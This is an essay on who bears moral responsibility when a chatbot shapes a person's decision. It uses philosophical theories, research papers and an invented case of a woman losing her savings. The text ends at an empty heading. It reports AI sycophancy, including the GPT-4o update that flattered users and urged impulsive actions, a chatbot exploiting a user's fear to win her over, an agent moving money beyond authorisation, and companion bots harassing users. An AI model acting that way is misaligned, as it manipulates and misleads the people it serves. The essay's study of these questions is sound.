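# Who is morally responsible when a chatbot shapes a person's decision

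## What responsibility means, and what changes when a tool can talk

Conversational AI systems are programs that hold a dialogue in ordinary language. They include general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, companion apps, and the assistants on bank and shop websites. People use them to look things up and to write, and some also ask them what to do. Anthropic, which makes Claude, took a million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and looked for people seeking personal guidance. About 6% were, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, and 11% of those, or roughly four thousand people, wanted advice about money.

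When this advice turns out badly, the blame might belong to the person who took it, the system that gave it, the company that built the system, several of these, or nobody. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but whether anyone should blame her is a separate question.

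A person is morally responsible for something they did or failed to do when it is appropriate to blame them, praise them or demand their reasons for it. People can be morally responsible without being legally liable. If a man promises to drive a friend to a hospital appointment and goes to the beach instead, he has wronged her, but she would be unlikely to win a lawsuit against him.

Answerability is narrower. A person is answerable for what happened if others can fairly demand that they explain and justify it, even if they don't deserve blame. A surgeon who made a sound decision and lost the patient still owes the family an explanation. The philosopher David Shoemaker treats answerability as a separate kind of responsibility, alongside accountability (who may fittingly be blamed) and attributability (whose character an act reflects). The survey *Responsibility Gaps* notes that others doubt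 the kinds are really distinct, and that Angela Smith would fit all of them under answerability. The distinction is useful here either way, because someone may have to explain what happened even when no one is to blame for it.

Being liable means that the law can make you pay compensation or punish you. If a baker's driver carelessly hits a parked car during a delivery, the baker will usually have to pay for the damage, even if she chose and trained the driver carefully.

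People also use "responsibility" to mean a duty to do something, as when parents have a responsibility to feed their children. A company can accept such a duty without admitting blame for anything in the past.

Philosophers also disagree more deeply, about what makes someone responsible at all. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace this disagreement to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Before Strawson, most philosophers assumed that facts about a person's capacities settle whether she is responsible, and that blame is right only when it matches those facts. Strawson argued instead that responsibility consists in our practices of resentment, gratitude and blame. The disagreement matters for machines because users do get angry at chatbots. On the older view, their anger is no evidence that the chatbot is responsible for anything, whereas on Strawson's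 view it is at least a place to start, although his followers usually add that the reaction must be a fitting one.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, one about control and one about knowledge.

The control condition requires that a responsible agent could have acted otherwise or guided what happened. Harry Frankfurt devised a famous case to separate these two requirements. Jones is thinking about doing something. Black wants him to do it and stands ready to interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that responsibility requires "guidance control", which means that the act must come from a process that, unlike hypnosis, is the agent's own and responds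 to reasons.

An adviser rarely takes away the listener's ability to refuse. Babushkina argues in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* that AI, unlike a gun to the head or a hurricane, leaves the user free to look for other information. She makes exceptions for cases where someone deceives or forces the user. So if a chatbot weakens its user's control, it probably does so in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, by making the user's thinking less responsive to the reasons that bear on the choice.

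Under the knowledge condition, a person is responsible for an act only if they knew, or should have known, what it might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. It seems we can blame John only if he was aware of what he was doing, of its moral significance and of its likely consequences. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he had an alternative. If John thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless the mistake was his own fault. Perhaps he works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet, or ignored the warning sign above the button.

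Philosophers disagree about how exact John's foresight must be for him to be blamed. Some require him to have believed that Mary might break her arm. Others require only that he believed somebody might get hurt, and many ask only what he could reasonably have foreseen. The disagreement matters for a company with millions of users, because its staff don't know them individually. If blame requires a belief about a particular user's injury, the company will almost never meet the condition. But a company that studies its own conversation logs may know that some users will come to serious harm by following the system's advice, which would meet the weaker requirement that it foresee harm to somebody.

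Five parties can be involved. The user makes the decision. The developer trains the model and decides how it behaves. The deployer offers it to users in a product, and may be the developer itself, as with ChatGPT, or another company, such as a bank that offers the model under its own brand. A third party who took no part in the conversation may suffer the harm, such as a husband who loses his savings when his wife loses hers. The system itself is certainly one of the causes, and may or may not be anything more. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, expects the division among developers, deployers and users to blur as people rely on these systems to draft their messages and recommend what they should do.

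### From supplying a fact to manipulating

People use most tools after making a decision. For example, someone decides to hang a picture and then picks up a hammer. Babushkina describes AI as a technology of cognition, "a sort of epistemic plug" that fits into the process of deciding. A conversational system can do this in several ways, all familiar from human advisers.

Suppose a man talks to a friend about whether to leave a steady job. She can supply a fact, such as that his notice period is three months. She can recommend that he leave. She can argue, giving reasons and answering his objections. She can encourage him by telling him he is braver than he thinks, which affects his confidence more than his reasoning. If they talk often, she can learn which considerations move him and which tone he trusts, and adapt what she says. Or she can manipulate him, by bypassing or exploiting his reasoning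 instead of engaging it. She might inflate his fear of staying, or make him doubt his own judgment so that he relies on hers. All of these except supplying a fact are forms of inducement, because they give him a reason or an urge to act, whereas someone who lent him money to live on would give him a means.

The order reflects how far the speaker enters into the other person's deliberation, not how wrong each form is. Encouragement may be what a frightened person needs, and a bare fact can do damage. Babushkina imagines a program that tells you how likely it is that an unseen animal is a dog, so that you can decide whether to take it home to your family. The program has an excellent success rate, but it has really learned to look for snow in the background of photographs of wolves. It gives you only a percentage, and you can't see where it came from.

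Manipulation is the hardest form to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts existing accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and finds counterexamples to each. Nagging, for instance, is neither hidden nor deceptive. Many of the definitions also require a manipulator who intends the effect, and it is far from clear that a chatbot intends anything. An earlier account by Klenk, which the entry also covers, partly avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influencing someone while disregarding whether the method shows that person any real reasons. Disregard is easier to find than intent, but this account leaves open whether the disregard belongs to the system or to the people who trained it.

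### Why chatbots go beyond supplying facts

A printed encyclopedia rarely gets past facts. Chatbots argue, encourage and adapt, and the causes lie in how companies train and design them.

Training on human approval is the best-known cause. After a model has learned to produce text, the developer gives it prompts, scores its answers and adjusts it to produce more answers like those that scored well. Some scores are based on people's preferences, usually as predicted by a second model. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model can become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with and flatters its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

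*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect. Training pushes the model towards endorsing a user's belief if, among the answers it would have given before this stage, those that endorse the belief receive a higher average reward than those that don't. Formally, the direction of the push depends on the covariance between endorsement and reward, which has the same sign as the difference between the two averages when every answer either endorses the belief or doesn't. A model can therefore become more sycophantic without anyone intending it. The paper also derives a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible.

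In April 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, describes how the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trial users liked it, then began withdrawing it three days later. The company wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". OpenAI thereby accepted a duty, but it is less clear how much blame goes with it.

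Approval is only part of the explanation, though. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preference judgments and found a fairly weak preference for agreement. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. The paper also studied automated grading, in which one model scores another against written criteria. When the team asked a model to write criteria for pleasant-sounding values, the ones for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training a small model on 20 sets of such criteria produced unwarranted agreement in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values.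 The effect is modest, even though the team had picked values likely to show it. Still, developers have a choice over grading criteria that they don't have over their users' tastes.

Memory had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, much as an assistant with a memory does. Unwarranted agreement rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of about 7. A profile of someone else made little difference. The study used synthetic profiles and questions written to elicit unwarranted agreement, so these figures do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Even without a profile, unwarranted agreement was far more common with users who signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement (34.2%) than with users who seemed open to it (14.0%).

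Companies also give chatbots a friendly persona because people like it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and saw their error rates rise by 10 to 30 percentage points on consequential tasks. The trade-off was especially strong when users expressed vulnerability. In their summary of the work, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) add that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate a user's false beliefs. Klenk suggests that a chatbot's manner matters because fluent, responsive text makes it tempting to treat the text as coming from someone who understands, even when we know better. Users may then defer to the system's "judgment" as they would to a colleague's.

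Finally, a chatbot is always available, while friends get tired of a subject or need to sleep. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that some users kept returning for instructions over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, asking what to text a romantic partner and apparently sending its wording unchanged. Conversations with a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. To that extent, a company that trains a chatbot on such ratings encourages the conversations it should worry about.

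In a study of personal guidance, Anthropic used an automatic classifier that found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company then added training data on guidance, and its next model, Opus 4.7, had half the earlier model's rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, but if they are right, developers have a good deal of control over how sycophantic their systems are, and control is one of the two conditions for blame.

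### Ana's savings

An invented case helps keep the questions apart. Ana has saved for fifteen years when a friend who is opening a restaurant offers her a share in it. The friend is honest and the plan is not absurd. Ana invests everything she has, the restaurant closes within a year, and she loses all the money. These facts stay the same in the four versions that follow.

In version 1, Ana reads a printed guide to investing in small businesses. Its author has never heard of her and wrote the same words for every reader. She finds the parts that apply to her and does all the weighing herself.

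In version 2, Ana asks a chatbot her questions, such as what a partner owns if the business fails and how long new restaurants take to make a profit. She still chooses the questions and weighs the answers. But the chatbot now writes the answers for her, and nobody checks them before she reads them. She may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Does it matter that no author wrote these answers, or is the chatbot just a guide that is easier to search?

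In version 3, the chatbot spends a month arguing for the investment and praising Ana's courage. One evening she mentions that she is afraid of being poor in old age. A week later, when she hesitates, the chatbot brings up that fear and answers it. Ana can still say no at any time, so on one reading of the control condition, nothing has changed. On the other reading, it matters whether her thinking still responds to the reasons against investing when her main conversation partner keeps countering them. The knowledge condition is also harder to apply. The system's memory now contains the fact that these savings are all she has, but no one at the company has read it, so it is unclear whether the company knows this or should have known it.

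In version 4, the system also moves the money. This makes it an agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks in the world as well as producing text for a person to act on. Ana types "all right, let's do it" and the transfer goes through. In the other versions, only she could take the last step, at the bank or on its website, and she had a little time to think again. How much losing that step matters may depend on whether she confirmed this particular payment or gave a general permission weeks earlier and forgot about it.

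If half of the savings had belonged to Ana's sister, there would also be someone who lost money without making any choice at all.

People hold four main views on cases like this one. Some hold that Ana is responsible because she made the decision and the chatbot was only her tool. Others hold that a system that gives reasons and responds to them can bear some responsibility. A third group holds that nobody is fully responsible, because no party had enough control and knowledge to deserve as much blame as the loss seems to warrant. A fourth holds that several parties share the responsibility, and that the developer bears the most because it decided how the system would treat its users.

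## The view that the user decides and the system is only an instrument

On this view, Ana's chatbot is an instrument, like the printed guide. She used it to help her think, and the decision was hers. Defenders base their arguments on what a chatbot is, what we owe to adults, and what happens when people start blaming machines.

### A chatbot cannot wrong anyone

1. Only something that can mean what it says, and treat its acts as its own, can wrong a person.
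2. A chatbot can do neither.
3. So a chatbot cannot wrong its user. It belongs with books and search engines, which can mislead people without wronging them.

Keshet (2026) defends this view at length in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. Keshet argues that responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", meaning that the agent undertakes to do things, can tell later whether it has done them, and can own or disown the result. Such agency requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only broken, because its reading means something only to the people who look at it.

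Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer. A model calculates how likely each possible next word is and then picks one, often partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet denies that this variation is choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of a result. Keshet also denies that models choose when they write out their reasoning first. They may produce several explanations and select the most common one, but on Keshet's account they don't recognise any of them as a reason.

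Keshet's description of training is incomplete, though. It says that models learn to predict the next word of existing text and that sampling plays no part in this. In the reinforcement learning described earlier, the model samples the answers that are scored. Keshet could reply that the scores still come from outside. The argument would then depend on the claim that no such mechanism could have meanings of its own, which is what an opponent would dispute.

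Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) separately support the comparison with books in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They class these models with writing, print and library catalogues, as ways for people to use what others have learned. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues add that, unlike a catalogue, the models also rearrange and reconstruct this material.

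That difference has already mattered in court. According to the Prindle Institute (2026), a German court held Google responsible for a defamatory AI summary, partly because the program had invented the content. An ordinary search result, by contrast, shows content that someone else wrote. Print isn't free of responsibility either, since it acquired editors and libel laws, as Farrell and colleagues point out.

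### Adults are the authors of their choices

1. To respect an adult is to treat what she does after weighing the reasons as her own act.
2. Ana read the reasons for investing, weighed them and invested.
3. Blaming whoever supplied the reasons treats her as something that others operate.
4. So respect for Ana means leaving the responsibility with her.

In the 1970s the philosopher T. M. Scanlon used a similar idea to limit when a state may restrict speech. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he distinguished speech that changes your reasons, such as a threat or the offer of a reward, from speech that illuminates them, such as persuasion. In his view, the state may punish someone for making a threat, but not merely for making an argument that convinced somebody to do harm.

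It is also hard to see why someone who advises a bank robbery would be less responsible for it than the getaway driver, a question raised in the notes. Scanlon later gave up autonomy as the basis for his principle. In any case, a theory of what the state may forbid does not rule out blaming an adviser whose advice the state should allow.

The last step is weak, because Ana can be the author of her decision without being the only person responsible for it. If a human friend had carelessly talked her into investing, she could accept that the choice was hers and still be angry with the friend, and her anger would not show a lack of self-respect. In law, a free later choice can break the causal link to an earlier act, but that rule also has to be justified.

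The argument also assumes that the user weighed the reasons herself. Sharma and colleagues describe a pattern in which users kept asking a chatbot whether their spending, dating or career choices were all right, in conversations of roughly ten to two hundred or more exchanges. These users often adopted the chatbot's "should" and "must" as their own standards without any independent moral reasoning. A defender can answer that relying on an adviser is itself a choice, as when someone follows a doctor or a priest. This is a good answer when the person picked the adviser with some care, but it is less convincing when she gradually came to depend on the chatbot during a long conversation.

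### Blaming the machine lets people excuse themselves

1. People decide whether to build a machine, what it is for and how to use it.
2. A machine cannot take blame or punishment in their place.
3. If we blame the machine anyway, the people who made those decisions escape.
4. So we should not treat machines as responsible.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues for this view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). Her thesis, milder than the title, is that robots should be "servants you own" and that nobody should mistake them for persons. She counts a digital assistant that listens and talks as a robot. Her example is an unstaffed railway station, which works well until a train fails to stop at six on a Sunday morning and there is nobody to apologise or find you a taxi to the airport. By automating the station, the company has reduced its responsibility from what a person on duty could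 reasonably do to what a machine can do.

An apology from a chatbot would not fill the responsibility gap. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025) argue that a chatbot can produce only a rote apology, because it lacks the capacities a real one requires.

Bryson has since revised the argument but kept its conclusion. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) concede that AI systems in public offices are no longer simply tools, because they are general-purpose and partly autonomous. They still argue that only humans should be held responsible, because holding someone responsible works only if penalties reliably deter them. Penalties can't reliably deter a program, since an operator can delete its memory or remove whatever made it avoid them. Shutting down a misbehaving system is therefore not a punishment. An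 organisation that treats the system as a moral agent creates what they call an "ethics sink", in which the system is wrongly blamed and the humans' responsibility is hidden.

In her May 2026 letter *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) calls the 2010 chapter early work and extends the point to the law. She writes that if we gave responsibility to something a company can manufacture and copy quickly, it would become "just a vector of power for capital".

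This argument is about what blame is for, so it will not persuade someone who thinks a wrongdoer can deserve blame whether or not blame deters. It is much stronger as practical advice, but most of the people it stops from hiding behind a machine are not users. Bryson's examples are a railway company, an army and a public office. A developer that blames its chatbot does what she warns against, and her argument does not justify blaming the customer instead.

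### What users owe when they rely on a model

If a chatbot is an instrument, its user should learn to handle it. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) warn against treating the model as an authority that produces knowledge on request. Users should instead give it evidence to work with, or have it retrieve checkable sources. The paper proposes five principles for users: allowing that they may be wrong, asking the model to show uncertainty, checking its sources, avoiding deceptive framing, and giving it only tasks that suit it. Germani and Spitale leave consequential decisions to people.

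If Ana had asked the chatbot to "show me why this restaurant is a good investment", her request would have assumed the answer. She would have done better to ask for the strongest case on each side and the facts that would decide between them, then check those facts elsewhere. Telling the chatbot to act as a financial adviser might have changed its answers but would not have given it an adviser's expertise.

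These are reasonable demands, and a user who ignores all of them has less reason to complain. But they are hardest on the people who most need advice. Germani and Spitale accept that someone who knows little about these systems may be unable to tell whether the precautions have worked, and that more of the burden then falls on the system's design. No prompt can guarantee a true answer or fully correct for biased training data. They conclude that developers, institutions and societies share responsibility with users, each according to their influence.

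### How far a chatbot resembles a book

After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people blamed the novel for a reported rise in suicides among young men. Voinea, Register and colleagues use this case in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) to compare novels, video games and chatbots. They hold that users of all three engage in make-believe, and that fiction can move people who know it isn't real. They also draw four contrasts.

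| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's control after release | Almost none | Some, through updates | Some, through updates and live monitoring |
| Content | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with each user |
| User's part | Interprets a finished text | Acts within set rules | Helps to create the conversation |
| Pattern of use | Separate sittings | Varies, usually with clear stopping points | Can run through the whole day |

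The comparison fits companion apps best. Ana believed the chatbot's statements about restaurants rather than pretending they were true, so her case is closer to reading a guidebook than a novel. But the contrasts concern how each medium works, so they also apply to advice.

The strongest objection to the instrument view is that the maker keeps control of the system after release. Goethe could not alter copies of his books once they were sold, but the company behind the companion app Replika changed its chatbots after finding that they were sexually harassing users. A user cannot be fully in charge of an instrument that somebody else keeps adjusting. These adjustments don't stop the chatbot from being an instrument, just as regular servicing doesn't stop a lift from being a machine.

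The comparison with a book is also weaker because a chatbot gives different users different answers. Thousands of people read the same guide to investing, and some of them will notice its mistakes and complain. Nobody else reads the answers that a chatbot writes for Ana, so she loses a check that she probably didn't know she relied on.

Users' active engagement supports the instrument view. Chatbot users choose a character, correct replies they dislike and decide where the conversation goes, none of which a reader of *Werther* can do. Voinea and colleagues cite Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and specified that he should be "dominant, possessive, and protective". She asked for much of what she got, but the model also added to it by giving Leo two other lovers, a detail that built on fantasies she had shared. Steering the conversation therefore gives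 the user a larger part in what happens, but not the only part. Voinea and colleagues argue that it does not free the company from responsibility either.

The pattern of use matters less. Continuous use is a serious problem only when something in the design or in the user's situation makes it hard to stop. A chatbot is always available on the phone, whereas a chapter ends and leaves the reader time to think. This difference is relevant to the argument from respect, because people need time away from whoever is supplying reasons in order to weigh them. But a dictionary app is always available too, and Ana could have put the phone down.

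### A tool also has a maker

"The system is a tool" and "only the user is responsible" are different claims, but people often wrongly infer the second from the first. OpenAI came close to doing so when it responded to a lawsuit over the death of teenager Adam Raine by pointing to his misuse of ChatGPT. But makers are responsible for defective tools. In the 2010 chapter, Bryson writes that damage done by a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, but that the company may be at fault if the tool was badly made. Keshet likewise leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, also starts from the premise that chatbots are not people, and concludes that the companies providing them must answer for what the chatbots do.

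The conclusion that only the user is responsible also requires that the tool was sound and that the user was in a position to control it. Both are hard to show for a chatbot. If a saw blade snaps, everyone can see that something went wrong, but a chatbot that flatters its user may be doing exactly what its training rewarded, and people will disagree about whether that is a defect. On control, Schmitz and Bryson require that people who work with an AI system can verify that it is functioning correctly. They also cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for systems they could not control. A user can end up in that position as easily as an employee.

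### The verdict on Ana

According to this view, Ana is responsible in all four versions for investing her savings. She does not necessarily deserve blame, because she may have taken a reasonable risk and lost.

This view is persuasive for the printed guide and the question-and-answer chatbot. The user weighed the options herself and could have checked the answers with an accountant. If the chatbot gave her a false answer, she may have a complaint against the company, just as she might against the publisher of a careless guide.

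The month of argument and praise is a harder case. A strict defender of this view will say that she could have stopped at any time and kept going back because she liked what she read. A defender who follows Bryson will agree that the chatbot did her no wrong, but will ask why the company built an adviser that used her fear of poverty to answer her doubts. If that was a fault in the product, the company shares responsibility with her.

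On this view, when the system moves the money, "all right, let's do it" counts as an instruction, like a standing order at a bank. Ana is responsible for the transfer if she authorised it. If the system went beyond what she authorised, it malfunctioned, and she is not solely responsible for the loss.

If half the money belonged to Ana's sister, respect for Ana's choices is no reason to make the sister bear that loss, because she made no choice herself. On the instrument view, the sister should seek compensation from Ana first, and Ana cannot excuse herself by saying the chatbot told her to do it.

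## The view that the system itself can bear responsibility

Suppose a human friend had spent a month talking Ana into the investment, as the chatbot does in version 3. Most people would say he is partly responsible for her loss, even though she made the decision. Those who think a system can be responsible ask what the friend has that the chatbot lacks.

Supporters of this view start from how we judge each other. We hold a friend responsible because he can take in reasons, weigh them, act on them and correct himself when he is wrong, even though we can't inspect his consciousness. If these abilities are what make someone responsible, it shouldn't matter whether cells or silicon produce them. A chatbot that argues and adapts appears to have some of them, so it may meet part of the standard. We would have to study the system to find out how much.

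*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two replies from sceptics. Some deny that such abilities are enough without consciousness, while others accept the standard but deny that chatbots meet it. Some sceptics say that current systems act in line with reasons but not for those reasons. A satnav that takes you around a traffic jam does what there is good reason to do, but few people would say that it had a reason.

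### Agents without minds

One early version of the view does not require an agent to have a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) count something as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, meaning that it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of features an observer has chosen to look at.

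The choice of level matters for chatbots. Ana sees only the messages, so to her the chatbot changes how it talks as it learns about her. An engineer sees a model whose internal settings stay the same all month, plus a growing file of notes that the software adds to each question. To the engineer, the rule never changes and only the input gets longer. For both observers, an ordinary chatbot is a weak case of autonomy because it waits for a message before acting.

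Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect it and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for financial advice were never encouraging people to put all their savings into one business, Ana's chatbot would violate it.

But Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility. Their moral agents need no free will or mental states, and animals can qualify. On their account, we could say that the chatbot acted badly, and withdraw it, without blaming it. Others think even the word "agent" goes too far. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, would call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it.

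### The comparison with companies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) argues that a company can itself be a fitting target of blame, over and above its staff, in cases like the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, and that an AI system could be one too. The ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster.

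List sets three conditions for moral responsibility. The agent must be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond appropriately to its judgements. It must have, or have reasonable access to, the information it needs to judge its options. And it must control which option it takes. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through its procedures, for example by using an ethics committee, and outsiders can challenge its conduct and get reasons in reply. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such an agent "conversable".

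List sees no reason in principle why a computer could not be conversable, though in 2021 he thought existing systems fell well short. He also holds that a system must qualify as responsible on its own merits. It isn't responsible just because it does enormous damage and no human is much to blame, any more than a hurricane would be.

ChatGPT appeared the year after List's paper, and chatbots are now very conversable in a literal sense. A chatbot will give reasons for a recommendation when asked, and will often revise its answer when the user objects. But it may also revise its answer when the user is merely annoyed and offers no reason. This sycophancy counts against the claim that a chatbot responds to reasons, since it means the system is partly tracking what the user wants to hear. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the values a model expresses can depend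 heavily on how a question is worded, and treats this as evidence against robust moral competence. People are inconsistent too, so findings like these can only show that a model falls short by some degree.

List discusses a weak point in the comparison with companies. A company may respond to reasons only because its members do. When a board listens to a complaint, people do the listening, and a chatbot has no members. List answers that the whole must have the capacity to respond to reasons, however that capacity comes about. That may be right about what responsibility requires, but the example of companies doesn't show that something could have this capacity without any human minds inside it.

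### Free will without randomness

More recent defences deal with language models directly, and several draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that free will can exist in a world where everything has a cause. Porter (2024) argues that a language model's moral responsibility depends on whether it responds to reasons and has suitable values. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says we should ask whether the best explanation of what the system does treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives, rather than look for a mysterious property or for randomness in the algorithm.

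Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies a similar test to language models that have been given memory, planning and the means to act. To pass, a system must have goals, genuine alternatives and control over what it does. He examined only two cases, an agent that plays the game Minecraft and a fictional drone, and concluded that both pass. According to The Debrief, he thinks the approach would apply broadly to other systems built on language models. Both cases are closer to the system in version 4, which can move Ana's money, than to a chatbot that waits for her to type.

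Keshet's point that sampling isn't choosing doesn't refute these arguments, because they don't rely on randomness being a form of choice. A better objection is that a system can pursue goals flexibly without being able to question them. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, separates functional autonomy, robust free will and moral responsibility. On this account, robust free will requires the ability to revise your ultimate ends in the light of your values, and current language models have functional autonomy at most. If Ana's friend realised that he cared more about being liked than about her welfare, he could decide to change. But if training has made a chatbot too agreeable, the developer usually has to notice and retrain it.

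### Why a chatbot may only sound responsible

Functionalists define mental states by what they do. Keshet replies that matching a person's behaviour would not show that a model's states mean anything to the model. That is a fair point about behaviour, but most functionalists also care about how inner states cause one another, so Keshet needs to identify something missing inside the model.

Keshet's example of inconsistency is more persuasive. In one conversation, a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises, and in another it may generate a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Keshet also argues that because statistical correlations govern what models do, models don't respond to reasons. A defender can answer that following correlations and responding to reasons may be two descriptions of the same process,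 just as Ana responds to reasons even though electrical signals govern what her brain does.

Another objection, specific to advisers, draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle excuses people who act under force or in ignorance, and he ties moral blame to acts that come from deliberation. Philosophers have applied these conditions to artificial moral advisers, hypothetical apps that would give each user personal advice on moral questions. Such an adviser might have a lot of information about the user's circumstances, but if it cannot weigh the moral significance of an act in relation to a purpose, it does not deliberate in Aristotle's sense, and the user remains responsible. Good advice might even increase the user's responsibility, because she would know more about what she was doing.

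The last point depends on the advice being good. A chatbot that has answered Ana's doubts for a month may have left her understanding the risk less well than she did at the start. The argument also does not settle whether the company is responsible.

### Understanding, a stake and the ability to make amends

Critics of machine responsibility point to several things that a chatbot lacks, and some of these matter more for punishment than for blame.

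Blame seems to require understanding. We don't blame a small child who repeats a family secret to the neighbours, because she doesn't understand what is wrong with it. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires. Some argue that you can't understand what it means to hurt someone unless you have felt pain yourself, and that for a thing that feels nothing, values are only items in a catalogue. List's conditions don't include feeling. Someone born unable to feel physical pain can know perfectly well that hitting people is wrong, so understanding a particular harm can't require having felt it. But that person has presumably suffered in other ways, and a chatbot may never have suffered at all.

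A stake in the outcome seems less important. Suppose a dying man gives reckless advice about an investment that will pay off or fail after his death. He has nothing to gain or lose, but we can still blame him because he didn't care enough about the person he was advising. For Strawson, resentment is a response to this sort of indifference, or to ill will. If a chatbot can't care about anyone, it seems unable to be indifferent to Ana in this sense. So blame may require the capacity to care, even though it doesn't require a stake in the outcome.

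Punishment needs something that a penalty can affect, but blame doesn't, since we blame the dead. Bryson and Schmitz would object that holding someone responsible is pointless if penalties can't deter them, but that is a claim about when the practice is useful. Criminal punishment also assumes a defendant who can answer the charge. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* quotes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's warning that if a machine can't contest its guilt in court, punishing it turns into "discipline". A chatbot can now write a fluent speech in its own defence, but whether that counts as contesting the charge depends on whether it understands the charge.

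It is harder to see how a chatbot could make amends. Magnus and colleagues told Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that one of its wrong answers had cost them $130. It replied that it was really sorry, that their trust was important to it and that it wanted to help make things right. They compare such replies with the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest apologies. In such an apology, the person accepts blame and has the standing to do so, feels sorrow or guilt, and promises not to repeat the wrong. A recorded message that apologises for keeping you on hold has almost none of these features, and Magnus and colleagues think the same is true of a chatbot's apology.

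They argue in part that saying "I" in imitation of other people doesn't give a chatbot beliefs about itself. They also observe that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. Some of their points are out of date, such as the one about chatbots forgetting a conversation once the user closes it. But they add that even if a chatbot did better after apologising, this wouldn't show a change of heart. That seems right, and when a model does improve, as Anthropic's did on sycophancy, the credit usually belongs to the people who retrained it.

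Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending can be useful with a chatbot's statements of fact, but usually not with its apologies. Someone told to find Orion's belt and look up from there can find the right stars without believing in a hunter in the sky. Similarly, you can treat a chatbot's output as testimony and then check it. With an apology there is usually nothing in the world to check, and pretending it is real only leads you to imagine things about the chatbot. They make an exception for a future system that apologises more for graver mistakes and refuses to apologise when it has made none, because its apologies would carry information.

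A chatbot could still deserve blame, because people who never apologise can deserve it too. But blaming it is rather pointless for Ana, because she won't get remorse from it and it has no money of its own to pay her back.

### Whom people blame

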